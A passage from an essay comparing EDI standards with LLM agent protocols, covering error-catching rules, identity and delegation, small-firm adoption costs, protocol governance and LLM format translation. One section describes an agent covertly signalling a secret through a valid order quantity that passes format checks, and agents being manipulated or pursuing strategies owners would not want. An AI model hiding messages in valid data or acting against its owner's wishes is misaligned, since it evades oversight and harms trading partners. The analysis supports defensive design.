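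Some of the rules also work for reasons that are clear without a statistical study. A segment count reveals a truncated order whether or not the buyer and supplier trust each other, and a repeated order number reveals a duplicate. The causal claim is therefore secure for transmission errors, but the rules probably depended on the relationships between trading partners to prevent errors of meaning. API Evangelist's *What can EDI teach us about APIs?* (2026) similarly argues that agreeing on what the documents meant was harder than sending them, and that EDI has lasted because it combined standards with contracts.

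Chrysler's history could better distinguish between the two explanations, because the company was exchanging electronic messages with suppliers from 1984, several years before the X12 deadline. If discrepancies fell when the same suppliers moved from Chrysler's earlier formats to X12, that would be good evidence that the common standard itself reduced them.

### Strangers, untrusted text and goals

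EDI's designers didn't have to plan for strangers, manipulative text or software that pursues goals, so their rules might seem irrelevant to LLM agents.

The best reply is that the rules apply to any message sent between two companies, regardless of what produced it. A supplier's software can reject an order with no unit code, a bad signature or a total above the agreed limit, whether a program, a language model or a clerk wrote it. This reply holds for any failure that is visible in a message, but it is much weaker when each message is valid and the harm lies in the decision behind it.

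The early internet's protocols were designed for users who trusted each other, and this became a security problem when strangers joined. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes the original network as small and mostly academic. Its protocols did not verify a message's source address, so an attacker could impersonate a trusted computer. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program that disabled more than 6,000 computers. Adding security afterwards was slow and expensive because so many systems already relied on the insecure versions.

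Signatures can prevent simple impersonation, but they may not show who authorised a request that one agent passes to another. Suppose the hardware chain's agent asks a freight company's agent to collect 40 cases of paint, and the freight agent asks the supplier's agent to release them. The supplier may receive valid credentials from the freight company and still not know whether the chain authorised the collection. *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* (Trent, 2026) describes this as the hard part of agent security, now that the same foundation backs A2A and MCP. EDI partners usually settled such questions in a contract before the first live order.

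The risks of giving an agent untrusted text change over time. Bucknall and colleagues compare attacks on agents with scams on people, which exploit human weaknesses that change very little. Developers update language models every few months, so an agent may lose one weakness and gain another. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that checks on identity and authority are essential but unlikely to be enough. An EDI translator that passes its tests in March will handle the same order the same way in June, but with an LLM agent, the partners would have to repeat the tests whenever either side changed its model.

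Goals cause a different problem, because an agent can reveal or signal information through a valid number. Eberhardt and Habiba built an example into the tests of their hotel-booking system. A planning agent holds a secret, s, that is either 0 or 1, and requests 20 + s rooms. The format check accepts both 20 and 21, so anyone who knows the code can read the secret from the order. The airlines in the fare-fixing case allegedly used dates and footnote codes in much the same way.

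The leak can be unintentional. If the chain's agent has an offer of £44 from one paint supplier and so proposes £43.50 to another, its proposal reveals something about the first offer. Eberhardt and Habiba found no format check that could prevent this, because the agent has to use private information to bargain well. A company can let a person choose the price to propose, use an auction with announced rules, or accept some leakage and try to limit it.

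So EDI's rules address many of the ways LLM agents could accidentally harm a trading partner. They protect less against an agent that someone has manipulated, and even less against one that has found a profitable strategy its owner should not want.

### What adoption cost small firms

The evidence on EDI's cost is mixed. Basic software for a personal computer could cost a few hundred dollars, but connecting EDI to a company's other systems could cost over $10,000, according to figures that Iacovou and colleagues cite. One small engineering firm in their study had annual sales of $250,000, about $15,000 in working capital, two computers and no fax machine. Full integration could have used up most of its working capital.

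The owner wanted EDI anyway, because the provincial government was the firm's largest customer and was planning to buy electronically. Of the five companies without EDI, the three that depended heavily on government business were willing to adopt it, and the other two were reluctant. A manager at one of the reluctant firms, which produced videos and printed material, expected EDI to be "a pain in the neck to implement" and feared that it would help smaller competitors win government work on price.

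Seven companies are too few to establish a general pattern, but a later survey of senior purchasing managers, *Research Report*, tested the same three influences. A company's readiness, the benefits it expected and outside pressure all predicted whether it intended to adopt EDI.

Pressure alone led to poor adoption. A company that prints each electronic order and types it into its accounts has paid for EDI but still does the retyping that EDI was supposed to remove. Iacovou and colleagues therefore advised large buyers to offer small partners money and technical help, as the furniture company's supplier had done.

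A large retailer could similarly require its suppliers' agents to use typed orders, signed mandates and receipts. Suppliers would probably comply. They could pay for the software and stay in business, but the retailer might get most of the benefit.

### RosettaNet and ebXML

Two later standards tried to cover much more than X12 did. One was RosettaNet, which electronics and computer companies founded in 1998 to standardise whole exchanges as well as documents. For a purchase order, it specified which company had to reply, with what message, and how quickly.

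ebXML was more ambitious. The United Nations body responsible for EDIFACT and a standards group called OASIS began it in 1999. Each company would publish a profile of the exchanges it supported in a form that software could read. Software would then combine two companies' profiles into a working agreement, so that even small companies with no previous connection could start trading.

Neither RosettaNet nor ebXML replaced X12 or EDIFACT. RosettaNet was used mainly in the electronics industry, where its founders could introduce it to their own suppliers. Part of ebXML survived as a way to deliver messages securely, and a descendant called AS4 now carries electronic invoices in Europe. Few companies used ebXML's profiles and automatic agreements. A2A has revived part of the idea with its "agent cards", which describe an agent's abilities and where to reach it, as *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability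 Protocols* (2026) explains.

A company with working EDI gained little from switching to a better standard until its partners switched too. Partly for the same reason, the internet's protocols, TCP/IP, beat a more elaborate rival, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). Bucknall and colleagues recount that the European Community, IBM and other large organisations supported OSI. Its committees wrote complete specifications before anyone had working software, while TCP/IP was already spreading through universities. By the early 1990s, many of the OSI committees were coordinating their work by email over TCP/IP.

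This history supports adding a few trading rules soon to protocols that companies already use, rather than designing a complete new protocol. By February 2026, about 15 months after MCP's launch, a researcher had identified more than 70,000 potential MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. The internet took around two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers.

Bucknall and colleagues also explain how encrypted web connections became common. A free service made the necessary certificates easy to obtain, browsers began to warn users about unencrypted sites, and the US government required encryption on its own websites. Free software for checking orders, warnings about unsigned ones and requirements from large buyers could similarly make signed orders common in agent trade.

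### Competing protocols and the bodies that govern them

The number of agent protocols is less of a problem than it sounds. Li and colleagues listed seven existing protocols and frameworks in 2025, but *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) describes the main ones as complementary layers. In *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, however, Edwards (2026) calls the field "a land grab in progress", with protocols competing for adoption in communication, tools, payments and identity. Edwards runs two companies in the identity business, but the overlap between the shopping protocols UCP and ACP supports the point.

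Some consolidation has already happened. IBM's protocol merged into A2A in 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the newly created Agentic AI Foundation that December, and A2A joined the foundation in August 2026. By late October the foundation had 305 members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). But belonging to the same foundation doesn't give protocols a common format for business documents such as purchase orders, and in early October none of the foundation's six projects was a shopping or payment protocol.

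The foundation also gives most of its members little power. Eight "platinum" members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, each appoint one person to the governing board. The gold members share one representative, and the remaining members have none. The charter allows no more than eight platinum members, and for the first three years Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter. Two lead maintainers hold their positions for life and have the final say over MCP.

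Bucknall and colleagues contrast this with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops most internet protocols. A committee of ten randomly chosen contributors appoints many of its leaders, and contributors can start a process to remove them. Large companies still have considerable influence because they can pay employees to take part full-time. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge the argument that a small leadership can keep a fast-growing protocol coherent, and they don't accuse anyone at the Agentic AI Foundation of abusing power.

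The arrangement may still be a poor one for trading rules. Users of X12 kept their standard in 1995, but a paint manufacturer has no comparable influence over whether A2A requires a unit code. Its industry could write its own rules on top of A2A, much like an EDI implementation guide, but other industries would do the same, and agents would again have to handle many dialects.

### Can a model do the mapping?

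Dialects would matter much less if software could translate between them cheaply. In *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, Marro and Torr (2025) argue that LLM agents can do this. A model can read descriptions of two data formats, work out which fields correspond and write a program to convert data from one to the other. Marro and Torr expect this to reduce weeks of engineering to a few prompts and make translation nearly free. Marro also worked on Agora, the protocol that lets agents agree on a format.

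Experiments in other fields are encouraging. *LLM-Driven Approach to Modeling Tool Interoperability in Automotive Domain* (2026) tested two models on four conversions between formats for describing vehicle hardware. Both models preserved every expected element without hand-written conversion rules. Some output had syntax errors, which ordinary validation software can detect. *Large Language Models for Automating Clinical Data Standardization* (2025) found that models could map hospital data to a common health standard, though the method still needed improvement.

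Neither experiment used X12 or EDIFACT, and good tests on real purchase orders are hard to find. Orders may be harder in one respect, because their meaning often depends on facts outside the document. A model can learn from a guide that CA means "case", but not that a clerk at the chain has assigned CA to single brushes.

Marro and Torr acknowledge that agents can invent correspondences between fields or leave out important ones, and that this can corrupt data without anyone noticing. If a supplier has a model translate 1,000 orders a day directly and it gets 99.9% right, about one order a day will be wrong, and nobody will know which. If the model instead writes a translation program once, the program will repeat any mistake in every order it affects, so test orders have a good chance of exposing it. The supplier will need a new program when a retailer changes its guide. Marro and Torr suggest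 recording a version number with each translator and publishing changes in a form that software can read.

Cheap translation would also solve only part of the small firms' problem. The engineering firm in British Columbia did nearly all its work by hand, so with a perfect translator it could have read the order but would have had no system to connect it to. An LLM agent that can operate ordinary software might type the order into the firm's accounting program. Marro and Torr report that agents' success rate on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, rose from about 9% in March 2023 to 72% in January 2026, compared with 78% for people. Newer agents are probably better, but the agent would still be retyping orders, and the firm would need some way to check the result.

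The cost of adopting EDI's rules has therefore probably fallen, although nobody has yet shown by how much. A company could find out with fairly little risk by having a model write a new translator for each customer's guide, running a year of old orders through the translators, and comparing the output with that of its existing EDI software. Any difference would be an error in one or the other. The company would miss cases where both made the same error unless it also compared the orders with what its customers had actually wanted.
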